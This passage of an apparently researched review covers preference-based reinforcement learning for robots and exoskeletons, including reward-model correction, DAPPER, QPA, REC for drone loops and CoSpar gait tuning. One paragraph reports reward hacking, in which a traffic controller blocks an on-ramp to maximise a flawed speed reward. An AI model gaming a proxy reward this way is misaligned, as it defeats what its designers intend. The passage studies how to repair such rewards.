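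PEBBLE received no guess, so this comparison mainly measures how much having a guess helps. Comparing the full method with training on the guess alone is a better test of the correction. Training on the guess alone reached at most 60% success on Button Press and Door Unlock and almost never succeeded on the image tasks, while the full method solved them. Adding a guess also improved SURF and MRN.

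Answering 5,000 queries would take a person four to seven hours, so the tests with smaller budgets matter more for real robots. The researchers cut the queries per round from 50 to as few as 5, or asked for feedback only every 20,000 steps. With 5 per round, the total is 500 queries over 500,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases, while the handwritten and GPT-5 guesses kept success rates of 85% or higher. The imitation reward performed poorly when the rounds were small.

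### Wrong labels and wrong guesses

The Toronto team also tested two kinds of unreliable teacher on Button Press. The *stochastic* teacher follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs. The *mistaken* teacher answers a fixed share of queries wrongly, no matter how obvious the right answer is. The table shows final success rates. The method without a first guess at the reward is PEBBLE in the first column and MRN in the other two.

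| Guess | Stochastic | 10% mistaken | 15% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Imitation | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

A first guess at the reward helps a great deal when labels are noisy, but performance drops steeply between 10% and 15% noise. Whether that drop matters in practice depends on which mistakes people make. If they mostly confuse clips that are nearly equal, the first column is the better guide to real use.

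The method can work even when the guess is wrong. When the researchers reversed the handwritten guess for Button Press, so that it rewarded staying away from the button, a robot trained on the guess alone learned nothing, but the full method still reached 100%. The correction receives the guess as an input, so it can learn to subtract twice the guess, which turns the reversed guess back into the original. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 labels, the model's predictions agreed with the true reward almost every time. On Door Unlock, however, the method with the reversed guess learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which uses no guess.

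A guess that is right except for a loophole may be harder to repair than one that is wrong everywhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, independently developed a similar additive method and used the Toronto method as a baseline. They tested both on four simulated tasks, none involving robots, in which the guess led to seriously bad behaviour. In a traffic task, for example, the guess rewarded high average speed, so the controlled cars blocked the on-ramp to keep other vehicles off the motorway. The Toronto method never did better than theirs and did worse on most tasks, even with a large number of simulated labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the guess did not guide exploration well enough. If every clip shows a blocked ramp, the labels can't teach the model that an open one is better.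 Their method therefore compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy, and even an untrained reference policy was useful.

### Five volunteers with the true return on screen

In the human study, five volunteers labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The budget was 400 queries, asked 20 at a time every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps. The first guess at the reward was the distance from the gripper to the object. Over five runs, the method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate.

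The interface displayed each clip's total true reward above the animation. The researchers told the volunteers to avoid ties and to use the number when they couldn't decide. This weakens the evidence about human feedback, because people make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and on those pairs the volunteers could copy the scripted teacher's answer. The volunteers sometimes preferred the clip with the lower number, but the researchers don't say how often.

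The comparison with PEBBLE is more reliable, since volunteers saw the number with both methods. The number may have helped PEBBLE more, if PEBBLE's clips were harder to tell apart. But the study doesn't show that 400 unaided human answers are enough. That count also isn't unusually low for this task, since SURF opened the window almost every time with 400 scripted labels.

### The Franka tests

*Residual Reward Models* also includes experiments on a physical Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a cube, push it to a goal, or pick it up and carry it to a goal. The policies were trained in simulation with labels from a scripted teacher, then ran on the physical arm without further training. The teacher gave 50 labels every 5,000 steps, so the last policies in the table had used up to 1,500 labels for reaching and up to 8,000 for the other two tasks.

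An attempt succeeded if the final distance to the target was at most 5 cm. The researchers tested policies from three points in training:

| Task | Simulator steps | PEBBLE | With a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
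| Pick and reach | 400,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Pick and reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

The researchers say each success rate comes from five policies with 20 attempts each, but 100 attempts can't produce a rate of 33.3%. All the rates would fit 60 attempts, the number left if the researchers dropped the best and worst policies before averaging.

On the first two tasks, the guess mostly made learning faster, and the methods ended only 5 points apart. PEBBLE failed completely only at picking up the cube. The guess for that task was the distance from gripper to cube, and the reward used to generate the scripted labels included the same distance. The researchers' guess was therefore partly correct, and such a guess is easier to make when the reward has already been written down. The policies also needed the cube's exact position, which came from a printed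 marker on the cube and two calibrated cameras.

These results on the physical robot are much better than Hejna and Sadigh's on the same model of arm, though the limit for counting a reach as successful was twice as large.

### Letting a language model write the whole reward

A language model that can write a useful first guess could also correct it. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned reward model with code that GPT-4 rewrites after each round of feedback. The name stands for *in-context preference learning*, because the preferences go into GPT-4's prompt and don't change its weights.

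1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes six reward functions.
2. The computer trains a separate policy on each one and makes a video of the result.
3. A person picks the best video and the worst.
4. GPT-4 receives the two corresponding reward functions, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes six new ones.

After five rounds, the person chooses among the five winners. Yu and colleagues count the whole process as 49 queries. Each round counts as nine, because finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. The final choice adds another four. The person makes only eleven choices, two per round and one at the end, but has to watch 30 videos.

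The table shows scores (higher is better) on five simulated tasks. In the "no feedback" column, GPT-4 wrote as many reward functions but was given no information about which ones worked.

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 queries | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, scripted teacher | ICPL, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
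| Shadow Hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

Yu and colleagues claim at least a thirtyfold reduction in queries. But GPT-4 beat PEBBLE on all five tasks without any human feedback, so most of the advantage comes from the language model's pretraining. The comparison also favours ICPL because each figure is the best of five experiments, and an ICPL experiment trains 30 policies while a PEBBLE experiment trains one. Human feedback added about 19% to the score on Ant and 13% on Shadow Hand, but only about 1% on Humanoid and Allegro Hand, and the scores varied a lot between experiments.

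Preferences mattered more for making a simulated humanoid jump like a person, a task that is hard to specify in code. Most of GPT-4's rewards produced a jump in which the robot raised one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer chose a video in which the robot tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground, and later rounds turned this attempt into a jump with both knees bent. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback, though they all judged the same pair of videos.

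Seven volunteers gave feedback in these trials. Each experiment took two to three days because the volunteer had to wait several hours between rounds while six policies trained. Training 30 policies from scratch is feasible in a fast simulator but hardly feasible on a physical robot, which Yu and colleagues didn't use.

*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) avoids the wait by training the policy in advance. A simulated four-legged robot learned to follow any setting of five numbers, which specify its speed, pitch and a choice of three gaits. When a person asks for a "happy" walk, GPT-4 suggests several settings, the person ranks the resulting movements, and the computer fits the five numbers to the ranking. The robot can use the new setting immediately.

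With a scripted teacher, as few as four queries gave about half the error of ranking random settings. People preferred the resulting behaviour to that of competing methods 76% of the time, and the policy also ran on a physical robot, Pupper v3. So few queries are enough because only five numbers are left to learn. This also means that a person who wanted a movement those five numbers can't describe couldn't get it by answering more questions.

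## A legged robot and an acrobatic drone

In Hejna and Sadigh's trials with a person, the pairs that disagreement sampling picked often looked identical, and skipped questions still counted against the budget. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) designed a training method to address this problem and used it to teach gaits to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A team at the University of Zurich used preferences to teach a 220-gram drone to fly loops. Both teams trained entirely in simulation and then ran the finished policies on the real machines.

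### Why clips from a single policy look alike

Most preference methods train a single policy from beginning to end. Each round of labels changes the reward and the policy only a little, so the next clips show nearly the same behaviour as the last ones. Suppose a robot walks with its body 53 cm above the ground and its owner wants 45 cm. After a round of labels, it may walk at 52 cm. The next pair of clips then shows the robot at 52 cm and at 53 cm, and the owner can't see which is lower.

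Kadokawa and colleagues call this lack of variety *policy bias*. It also slows learning when the labels are good. Even if the reward model already favours a lower body, the policy has to change its old gait in small steps to reach that posture. PEBBLE's exploration phase produces varied behaviour, but the phase ends before the person is asked the first question.

### What preference discriminability measures

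*Preference discriminability* is how clearly a person can say which of two clips comes closer to what they want. For their experiments, Kadokawa and colleagues turned this into a number. They describe each clip by $n$ features, rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and measure the clip's distance from the ideal:

$$d(A) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lvert f_k(A) - f_k^* \rvert$$

Here $f_k(A)$ is the value of feature $k$ in clip $A$ and $f_k^*$ is the ideal value. The discriminability of a pair is the difference between the two distances, $\lvert d(A) - d(B) \rvert$.

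The main task had two features, body height (from 25 to 65 cm) and body tilt (from −10 to 10 degrees). The ideal was a level body at 45 cm.

| Clip A | Clip B | Distance of A | Distance of B | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm, level | 61 cm, tilted 8° | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 45 cm, level | 57 cm, level | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 37 cm, level | 53 cm, level | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

A person can easily tell apart clips of a robot at 37 cm and at 53 cm, but has no reason to prefer either clip because both positions are 8 cm from the ideal.

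To find out when people can no longer choose, Kadokawa and colleagues showed five participants the same 105 pairs, with a video of the ideal gait above each pair. Participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time when discriminability was low, but always made a choice when it was above 0.4. Their choices were right more than 80% of the time at every level of discriminability, and always right above 0.3. An answer took about seven seconds on average.

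Those answers were used to calibrate a scripted teacher, not to train a robot. The scripted teacher calls a tie whenever discriminability is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and otherwise answers correctly. This is more realistic than a teacher that can always rank two clips, but it still differs from people. At a threshold of 0.3, it can't choose between level robots at 45 cm and 61 cm, whereas the participants could judge some pairs even at the lowest levels of discriminability. The participants also made mistakes on close pairs, which the scripted teacher never does.

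### A new policy for every round

DAPPER (Discriminability-Aware Policy-to-Policy Preference-Based Efficient Reinforcement Learning) gets variety by discarding the policy's training after every round and starting again:

1. The computer trains a new policy from random starting weights, using the current reward model.
2. It pairs clips from the new policy with clips from earlier ones, and the teacher answers ten queries.
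3. The clear answers train the reward model. Clear answers and ties together train a *discriminator*, a second network that predicts whether the teacher could choose between two clips.
4. The computer keeps the policy for later comparisons and returns to step 1.

A policy with new random weights isn't tied to the previous gait, so a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different way of walking. The discriminator adds further variety through the reward:

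$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

$R^H$ is the score from the ordinary reward model. $R^D$ is the predicted chance that the teacher could choose between the new policy's behaviour and an earlier policy's, averaged over the earlier policies. Suppose one gait has $R^H = 0.8$ and $R^D = 0.3$, and another has $R^H = 0.6$ and $R^D = 0.7$. Their combined rewards are 0.50 and 0.66, so the robot learns the second gait, which has a slightly lower reward-model score but should be much easier for the teacher to judge.

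The discriminator only predicts whether the teacher could choose, so a gait that is clearly worse than the old ones earns as large a bonus as one that is clearly better. Only $R^H$ rewards better gaits more than worse ones. Kadokawa and colleagues found that weighting the bonus too heavily stopped the policy from settling on the target.

DAPPER also uses the discriminator to choose which earlier policy to compare with the new one. The chance of choosing a policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the discriminator's prediction, between 0 and 1. Kadokawa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. If the published formula and setting are right, the most favoured policy is at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the least favoured, so the choice is almost random and DAPPER's improvement must come almost entirely from the fresh policies and the bonus. They found that a larger $\alpha$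 produced more answerable pairs but reduced query efficiency, because the comparisons became too similar to one another.

Other methods also seek variety. *SENIOR* selects pairs of clips whose motion is easy to compare. *PB²* trains several policies together and rewards each one for reaching states that allow a network to identify which policy produced them. This makes the policies behave differently, but it would reward the robots at 37 cm and 53 cm for differing even though no one could rank them.

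### How many queries the gaits needed

Kadokawa and colleagues compared DAPPER with PEBBLE, SURF and a baseline similar to the 2017 method, using the calibrated scripted teacher and five runs per condition. They counted the queries each method needed to bring the gait within 0.02 of the ideal on the distance scale, which is about 1 cm of body height if the body is level. With the teacher's threshold at 0.4, none of the single-policy methods reached this target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER did, and removing its discriminability bonus more than tripled the number of queries it needed.

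They say DAPPER needs hundreds of queries, about a tenth of what earlier methods need. Their training times suggest a smaller advantage at the middle threshold, where DAPPER took roughly a fifth as long as the baseline whose rounds of practice were equally long. That implies it needed about a fifth as many queries.

DAPPER also beat the baseline when the teacher could rank every pair, so its advantage doesn't come only from asking questions the teacher can answer. Restarting training from scratch also helps, because the robot doesn't have to unlearn its old gait before responding to a corrected reward model. When the teacher's thresholds were set well above any the participants showed, DAPPER failed too, because it couldn't find enough pairs that the teacher could judge.

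An experiment with an AI labeller gives more direct evidence that the choice of pairs affects the quality of the answers. Kadokawa and colleagues had GPT-5 compare still frames from the clips, using the same instructions for DAPPER's pairs and the baseline's. GPT-5 left 24% of DAPPER's pairs undecided, and 85% of the choices it made were correct. It left 47% of the baseline's pairs undecided, and 62% of its choices were correct.

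In all these tests, the preferences had to determine fairly little. Hand-written constraints already required the robot to walk forward at about 1 metre per second without drifting sideways, turning or hitting anything. The reward model received the relevant features as inputs, so it didn't have to learn that the teacher cared about height and tilt. With two features, the labels only had to identify the preferred pair of values. The other measured tasks, which used four features for the timing of a trot and six for the trot and posture together, needed more queries. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on well-chosen features and that six may miss qualities such as smoothness.

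Kadokawa and colleagues ran one gait on the physical ANYmal, a low crawl with the body at 30 cm. The policy was trained in simulation, with randomised sensor noise and physical properties to prepare it for the real machine. They show the robot crawling but report no score for it, and they didn't run policies from the competing methods on hardware. Their query counts are for the other gaits. The physical test shows that a gait learned this way can work on a real robot, but all the evidence that DAPPER needs fewer queries comes from simulation with a scripted teacher.

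### Questions about behaviour the robot has left behind

A question can also be easy to answer but of little use. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp blocks. The software selects a clip it rates as informative, and the person's answer trains the reward model to penalize hurting people. This improves the reward model, but the robot still hasn't learned how to pick up a block.

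They call this *query-policy misalignment*, meaning that the labels improve the reward model in situations the current policy doesn't reach. PEBBLE is prone to this because it chooses clips from a store of past attempts, many of which come from policies the robot no longer uses. Disagreement sampling may add to the problem, since reward models' predictions tend to differ most for unusual behaviour.

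Hu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a task in which a point had to move from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. PEBBLE made eight queries, each comparing two five-step clips. Random sampling and disagreement sampling mostly selected clips from places the current policy rarely visited. PEBBLE learned faster when the queries used only recent clips.

A short calculation supports the remedy. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the steps that the current policy takes, let $\alpha$ be the critic's own average error, and let $\gamma = 0.99$ be the usual discount on future reward. The average error in the critic's estimate of the true total reward is then at most

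$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

An average error of 0.01 per step adds as much as 1 to the bound. Mistakes about situations the policy never reaches add nothing. However, the bound covers only how accurately the critic values what the robot already does. To improve, the robot also needs reasonable scores for things it hasn't tried yet.

The resulting method, QPA (Query-Policy Alignment), picks pairs at random from the robot's last 10 attempts on most tasks and from the last 30 to 60 on robot-arm tasks. It also draws half of the policy's training data from those attempts and makes 20 cropped versions of each labelled pair. The table shows average final results over five runs with an error-free scripted teacher.

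| Simulated task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA's gains on the walking robots are substantial. On the arms, it leads PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs is mostly around 40 points. Cropping accounts for some of the improvement, but adding only the recent-clips rule to PEBBLE also helped considerably on the walker and the cheetah. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store.

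QPA and DAPPER recommend nearly opposite ways of choosing clips to compare. QPA uses clips from the last few attempts, which Kadokawa and colleagues expect to look alike, while DAPPER deliberately brings back old policies. The type of teacher probably explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' scripted teacher can easily label closely matched pairs, but a person would skip many of them. The two approaches also partly overlap, because every pair in DAPPER includes a clip from the newest policy.

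Two later methods also ask relevant questions but guard against covering too narrow a range of behavior. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents PoLiCER, which chooses clips by how likely the current policy would be to produce them. This tests relevance more directly than a clip's age does, since an old clip can show something the robot still does. Heo and colleagues warn that such questions alone can give "overly localized guidance", in which the learner overfits to early feedback and overestimates reward. PoLiCER therefore uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and the critic. Heo and colleagues report better results than existing preference methods on walking and arm tasks.

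Zhu et al. (*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*) mix questions about the current policy's behaviour with questions about behaviour outside its range, and encourage the robot to explore just beyond what it already does. That seems a sensible compromise, because a reward model trained only on the current gait provides little information about the next one.

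### An informative question that a person can't answer

Suppose a person wants ANYmal to walk with its body at 45 cm. After a few labels, one reward model has come to favour a tall body and another a low one. The computer can ask about either of two pairs of level robots:

| Pair | Tall-favouring model's chance that the taller robot wins | Low-favouring model's chance that the taller robot wins | Person's answer |
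|---|---|---|---|
| 37 cm and 53 cm | 90% | 10% | can't decide |
| 45 cm and 57 cm | 84% | 16% | 45 cm |

Disagreement sampling picks 37 cm against 53 cm because the models' predictions differ more for that pair. It cannot detect that the person will have no preference, since their ideal is exactly halfway between the two. The other pair ranks slightly lower on disagreement, but the person can choose between its two heights, and that choice corrects the tall-favouring model.

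Whether the first question is wasted depends on how the software treats "can't decide". If it records a tie, the answer contradicts both models and is quite useful, which may partly explain why the extra ties did no harm in the *B-Pref* tests by Lee and colleagues. DAPPER leaves ties out of the reward model's training because a person who can't decide may think the clips are equally good or may just be unable to rank them. Asking answerable questions would probably save less with a method that learns from ties.

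### The drone's reward model

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a drone the *powerloop*, a manoeuvre of continuous vertical circles. An observer can easily recognise a good loop, but smoothness and timing are hard to put into a formula. Their method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), adds an estimate of uncertainty to Preference PPO, the updated version of the 2017 method.

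REC trains five reward models for the drone. At every step it takes the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation between them as the uncertainty. For a whole clip, the averages add up to $\mu$, and the squares of the standard deviations add up to $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

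where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability.

REC gives the same gap in scores less weight when the five reward models disagree more. For example, if two clips each last 62 steps, about 1.25 seconds at fifty decisions a second, and $A$ scores 1 more than $B$ in total, the Bradley-Terry model gives $A$ a 73% chance of being preferred, however much the reward models disagree. REC gives $A$ a 96% chance if the models differ by 0.05 at each step, and 67% if they differ by 0.2.

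Adding up the squares assumes that the errors at different steps are independent and largely cancel out. That is doubtful for a drone, because a reward model that misjudges upside-down flight will do so at every step of the inverted part of the loop. If the errors within each clip were perfectly correlated, the 96% in the example would drop to 59%. REC therefore probably overstates its confidence, although it still distinguishes familiar behaviour from unfamiliar.

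Three further devices keep the five models useful:

- A penalty holds the average standard deviation near 0.05, since the models could otherwise converge on identical scores. The researchers thus set the overall level of uncertainty, and training determines where it is higher or lower.
- The drone earns a random bonus that tends to be larger where the models disagree. This resembles RUNE's bonus, but it has no schedule that shrinks it over time.
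- After each round of labels, the computer tests the five models on the new answers and restarts the worst one from random weights.

In the main text, Merk and colleagues describe drawing the questions in equal shares from random pairs of clips, pairs on which the reward models disagree, and pairs that compare a new clip with one from before the last update. Their list of settings, however, gives half random pairs and half disagreement pairs. Comparing new clips with older ones would provide some of the variety that DAPPER gets from separate policies.

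### What the 88.4% measures

To measure performance, Merk and colleagues wrote a reward function for the loop. It rewards speed along a circle and penalises leaving the vertical plane or giving jerky commands. A scripted teacher used this function to supply 1,000 labels per run. The table shows the average score and standard deviation for the best policy from each of three runs, for the drone and the simulated walker.

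| Training method | Walker | Drone loop |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, no preferences | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| + uncertainty in the preference formula | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| + exploration bonus | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| + restarting the worst model (full REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

The drone reached 432 with the hand-written reward, 382 with REC (88.4% of 432) and 239 with Preference PPO (55.2%). Both percentages come from scripted labels in simulation, so they don't measure how well the drone learned from a person.

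They are also imprecise. With three runs and such large standard deviations, the gap between the two methods could be due to chance, and the 432 used for comparison is also uncertain. The walker results vary less and show a smaller gain. Merk and colleagues credit the probability formula and the exploration bonus with the largest individual improvements, but on the drone the bonus lowered the average, while restarting the worst model raised it by more than 200 points. Three runs per row are too few to safely attribute the gain to any one component.

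### One annotator and 1,000 labels

In the trial with human feedback, one person watched 1,064 pairs of simulated flights. The person couldn't judge 64 pairs, which the software replaced, leaving 1,000 labels. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. At 3 to 5 seconds per pair, labelling would take 53 to 89 minutes, so simulation probably accounts for most of the session.

The annotator was also the person who had written the reward function. Even so, the labels often contradicted it:

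| | Person chose first clip | Person chose second clip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function favoured first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward function favoured second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Leaving out ties, the person's answers matched the ground-truth reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about half expected by chance. That is far below the 75% label accuracy at which Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method began to fail, yet the drone learned the loop from these answers. Label accuracy is evidently a poor guide when the ground-truth reward doesn't describe what the person wants.

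Merk and colleagues conclude that the hand-written reward misses qualities such as smoothness and visual impression. That is probably part of the explanation, but other causes could produce the same number. Disagreement sampling selects difficult pairs, so agreement on ordinary pairs might be higher. The reward function penalises jerky commands, which an observer can't see directly. It also never scores a pair as a tie, however small the difference. The annotator chose the first clip in 56% of the pairs without ties, which may reflect a slight habit or the order in which the software presented the clips. Asking the same person about some pairs twice would show how much of the disagreement came from the annotator's inconsistency.

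The 60.7% therefore measures how often one hand-written reward function matched one person's preferences for one manoeuvre, not how well hand-written rewards match human preferences in general.

### The flights on a real drone

Merk and colleagues flew four policies on the real drone without further training: one trained on the hand-written reward, one trained with Preference PPO, and two trained with REC, one using scripted labels and the other human labels. All four performed continuous powerloops, which shows that these policies transfer to hardware. Because the policy from Preference PPO, the weaker preference method, also succeeded, the flights don't show that REC's policies fly better. Merk and colleagues present long-exposure photographs of the flights but no success rates or scores.

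They also trained a vertical figure of eight from human preferences, using the same settings as before, and the real drone flew it. This is a better demonstration of why preferences are useful, because nobody had to write a reward formula for the new manoeuvre. They argue that the approach lets non-experts specify new skills, though the annotator in the powerloop trial was an expert in the task. After the powerloop training run, the annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, and the count of 1,000 labels doesn't include that judgement.

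### How much practice the simulator provided

Neither query count would be practical without a fast simulator. For every ten queries, DAPPER trains a policy on 300 batches of 128 attempts, each 128 steps long. That is 4.9 million steps, or 27 hours of walking at ANYmal's fifty decisions a second. The simulator runs 128 robots at once and finishes these steps in 12 to 13 minutes. If a gait took 300 queries, a person would spend 35 minutes answering them over a session of almost seven hours. A single physical robot would have to walk for 34 days to collect the same data.

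The drone trained for 400,000 steps between rounds of ten questions, which is more than two hours of flight at fifty commands a second. Its full training run took 30 million steps, or about a week of flight. PEBBLE's walker trains for 20,000 steps between rounds of up to 140 questions.

Longer practice between rounds of questions reduces the number of questions needed because the policy has time to learn fully from the current reward model. The next clips then show how the last answers affected the policy's behavior, and expose any faults in the reward model. Kadokawa and colleagues' tests of the single-policy baseline give a rough idea of how many queries longer practice saves. When they cut the baseline's practice per round to a tenth, the total time it took to reach the target fell only to about 40%. Each round, including the time to answer ten questions, took less than a fifth as long,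 so the baseline must have needed about twice as many queries.

Failures in a simulator also don't damage the robot. Merk and colleagues found that simulated drones often got no further than an initial half-flip during training, which would probably crash a real drone.

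## Exoskeletons and robot arms with simple reward models

DAPPER and REC needed a simulator because the robot had to practise for hours between rounds of questions. A machine that can already do the task may need only the right settings and no practice. For example, an exoskeleton may come with a library of stable gaits, and feedback is needed only to find which of them its wearer finds comfortable. In studies of this kind, people judged the motion of a physical machine, usually while wearing it, and gave 12 to 30 answers per session.

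### Halving the possibilities

The simplest reward model scores a motion $\xi$ by a weighted sum of a few features:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

An engineer chooses the features $\phi$, and the person's answers determine only the weights $w$. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) apply this approach to a simulated Fetch robot arm. The features are the gripper's average and final distances to a target object and its average distances to the table and to an obstacle.

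With so few unknowns, the computer can maintain a *belief*, meaning a probability for every possible set of weights. This makes *active learning* possible, in which each question depends on the answers so far:

1. The computer draws 1,000 sets of weights from the current belief.
2. It uses them to find the most informative pair of motions, the one with the largest gap between the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own.
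3. The person picks the better motion.
4. The computer multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that those weights gave to this answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a person cares only about an arm's speed and its clearance from the table. Motion A is 10 cm per second faster than motion B but passes 4 cm closer to the table. If the person picks A, the extra speed must matter more to them than the lost clearance, which rules out every set of weights that implies the opposite. An ideal question rules out half of the remaining probability whichever motion the person picks. Ten such answers would narrow 1,000 equally likely sets of weights to about one.

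Learning is slower in practice, partly because people make mistakes. Someone who answers correctly 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits per answer, so it takes 19 questions to learn as much as from ten error-free answers that each halve the possibilities. Learning also takes more questions when the reward model has more weights. Ten halvings leave about a thousandth of the possibilities, which is very precise for one weight, but with six weights they narrow each one only to about a third of its range.

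A neural reward model has no such guarantee. One layer of the network in the FLoRA example has 65,536 weights, and ten halvings would narrow the range of each by about a hundredth of a percent. This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many different sets of weights produce the same scores. But nobody can list all the reward functions that a large network could represent, so the computer can't work out what share of them an answer rules out, or which question would rule out half. Disagreement sampling in PEBBLE compares three reward models, which are a tiny sample of the possibilities. The network also has to learn which features matter, whereas an engineer has already supplied them to the linear model.

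The guarantee is modest even for the linear model. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) builds on an earlier proof about asking the best single question each time. Given three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, this rule removes at least 95% as much of the belief. The proof assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the computer finds the best question. The guarantee also means little if no pair of motions the robot can produce divides the belief well, because even the best strategy would then learn slowly.

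### Choosing a gait from inside the exoskeleton

Atalante, made by the French company Wandercraft, is an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that moves its wearer's legs for them. Because the wearer makes no effort to walk, their energy use, the usual measure for tuning exoskeletons, doesn't show how comfortable a gait is. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a method called CoSpar, which asks wearers which gaits they prefer. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, which extends the method to more gait settings.

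Both methods replace the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every gait an estimated value and an uncertainty. The model mainly assumes that similar gaits have similar values. If a wearer prefers 14 cm steps to 10 cm steps, the estimate for 13 cm also rises, while the estimate for 18 cm stays uncertain. Unlike a weighted sum of the settings, a Gaussian process can represent a preference for a middle setting.

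To choose the next gait, CoSpar draws one possible value curve at random from the belief and picks the gait at its peak. Early in the session the curves differ widely, so the wearer tries varied gaits. Later, most curves peak in about the same place. The wearer compares each gait with the one before, so every trial after the first yields a comparison. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step, which is a simple form of comparative language feedback. The computer records the suggested gait as better than the one just tried.

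Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with CoSpar, which chose among 15 step lengths from 8 to 18 cm. Each then walked with the gaits that the model rated best, middling and worst, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits as the model predicted. Guessing would produce that result once in 216 times, but the gaits differed enough to make the test fairly easy. One participant also tuned two settings at once, again with 20 trials for each pair.

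CoSpar keeps an estimate for every combination of settings, which becomes impractical as settings are added. Six settings with ten values each give a million gaits, and the table of similarities between gaits has a trillion entries. LineCoSpar instead draws a random line through the gait it currently rates best and considers only the gaits on that line and those already tried or suggested. With ten points on the line, this set contains at most 68 gaits by the 30th trial.

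Six people who had never used an exoskeleton tested LineCoSpar, each completing 30 trials in about an hour. The six gait settings were step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each person then compared their predicted best gait with four random ones, without being told that the learning phase had ended. Four people chose the predicted gait every time, one chose it three times, and one chose it only once. Overall, they chose it in 20 of 24 comparisons, where chance would give 12, but the result for the person who chose it only once shows that the method can fail for an individual.

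The six people also preferred different ways of walking. A formula that favours dynamic walking, in which the body tips forward into each step, predicted all of one person's choices but only an eighth of another's. A formula that favours keeping the body balanced over the feet predicted all of that second person's choices.

The same approach also works for two-legged robots. *LineCoSparNLP*, the method in *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020), uses pairwise preferences to guide the optimisation program that generates the robot's gaits, so the user doesn't need to define good walking mathematically. In hardware experiments, it produced robust walking on a robot with springy legs, even though the program didn't model the springiness.

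### Hip exoskeletons in 2025 and 2026

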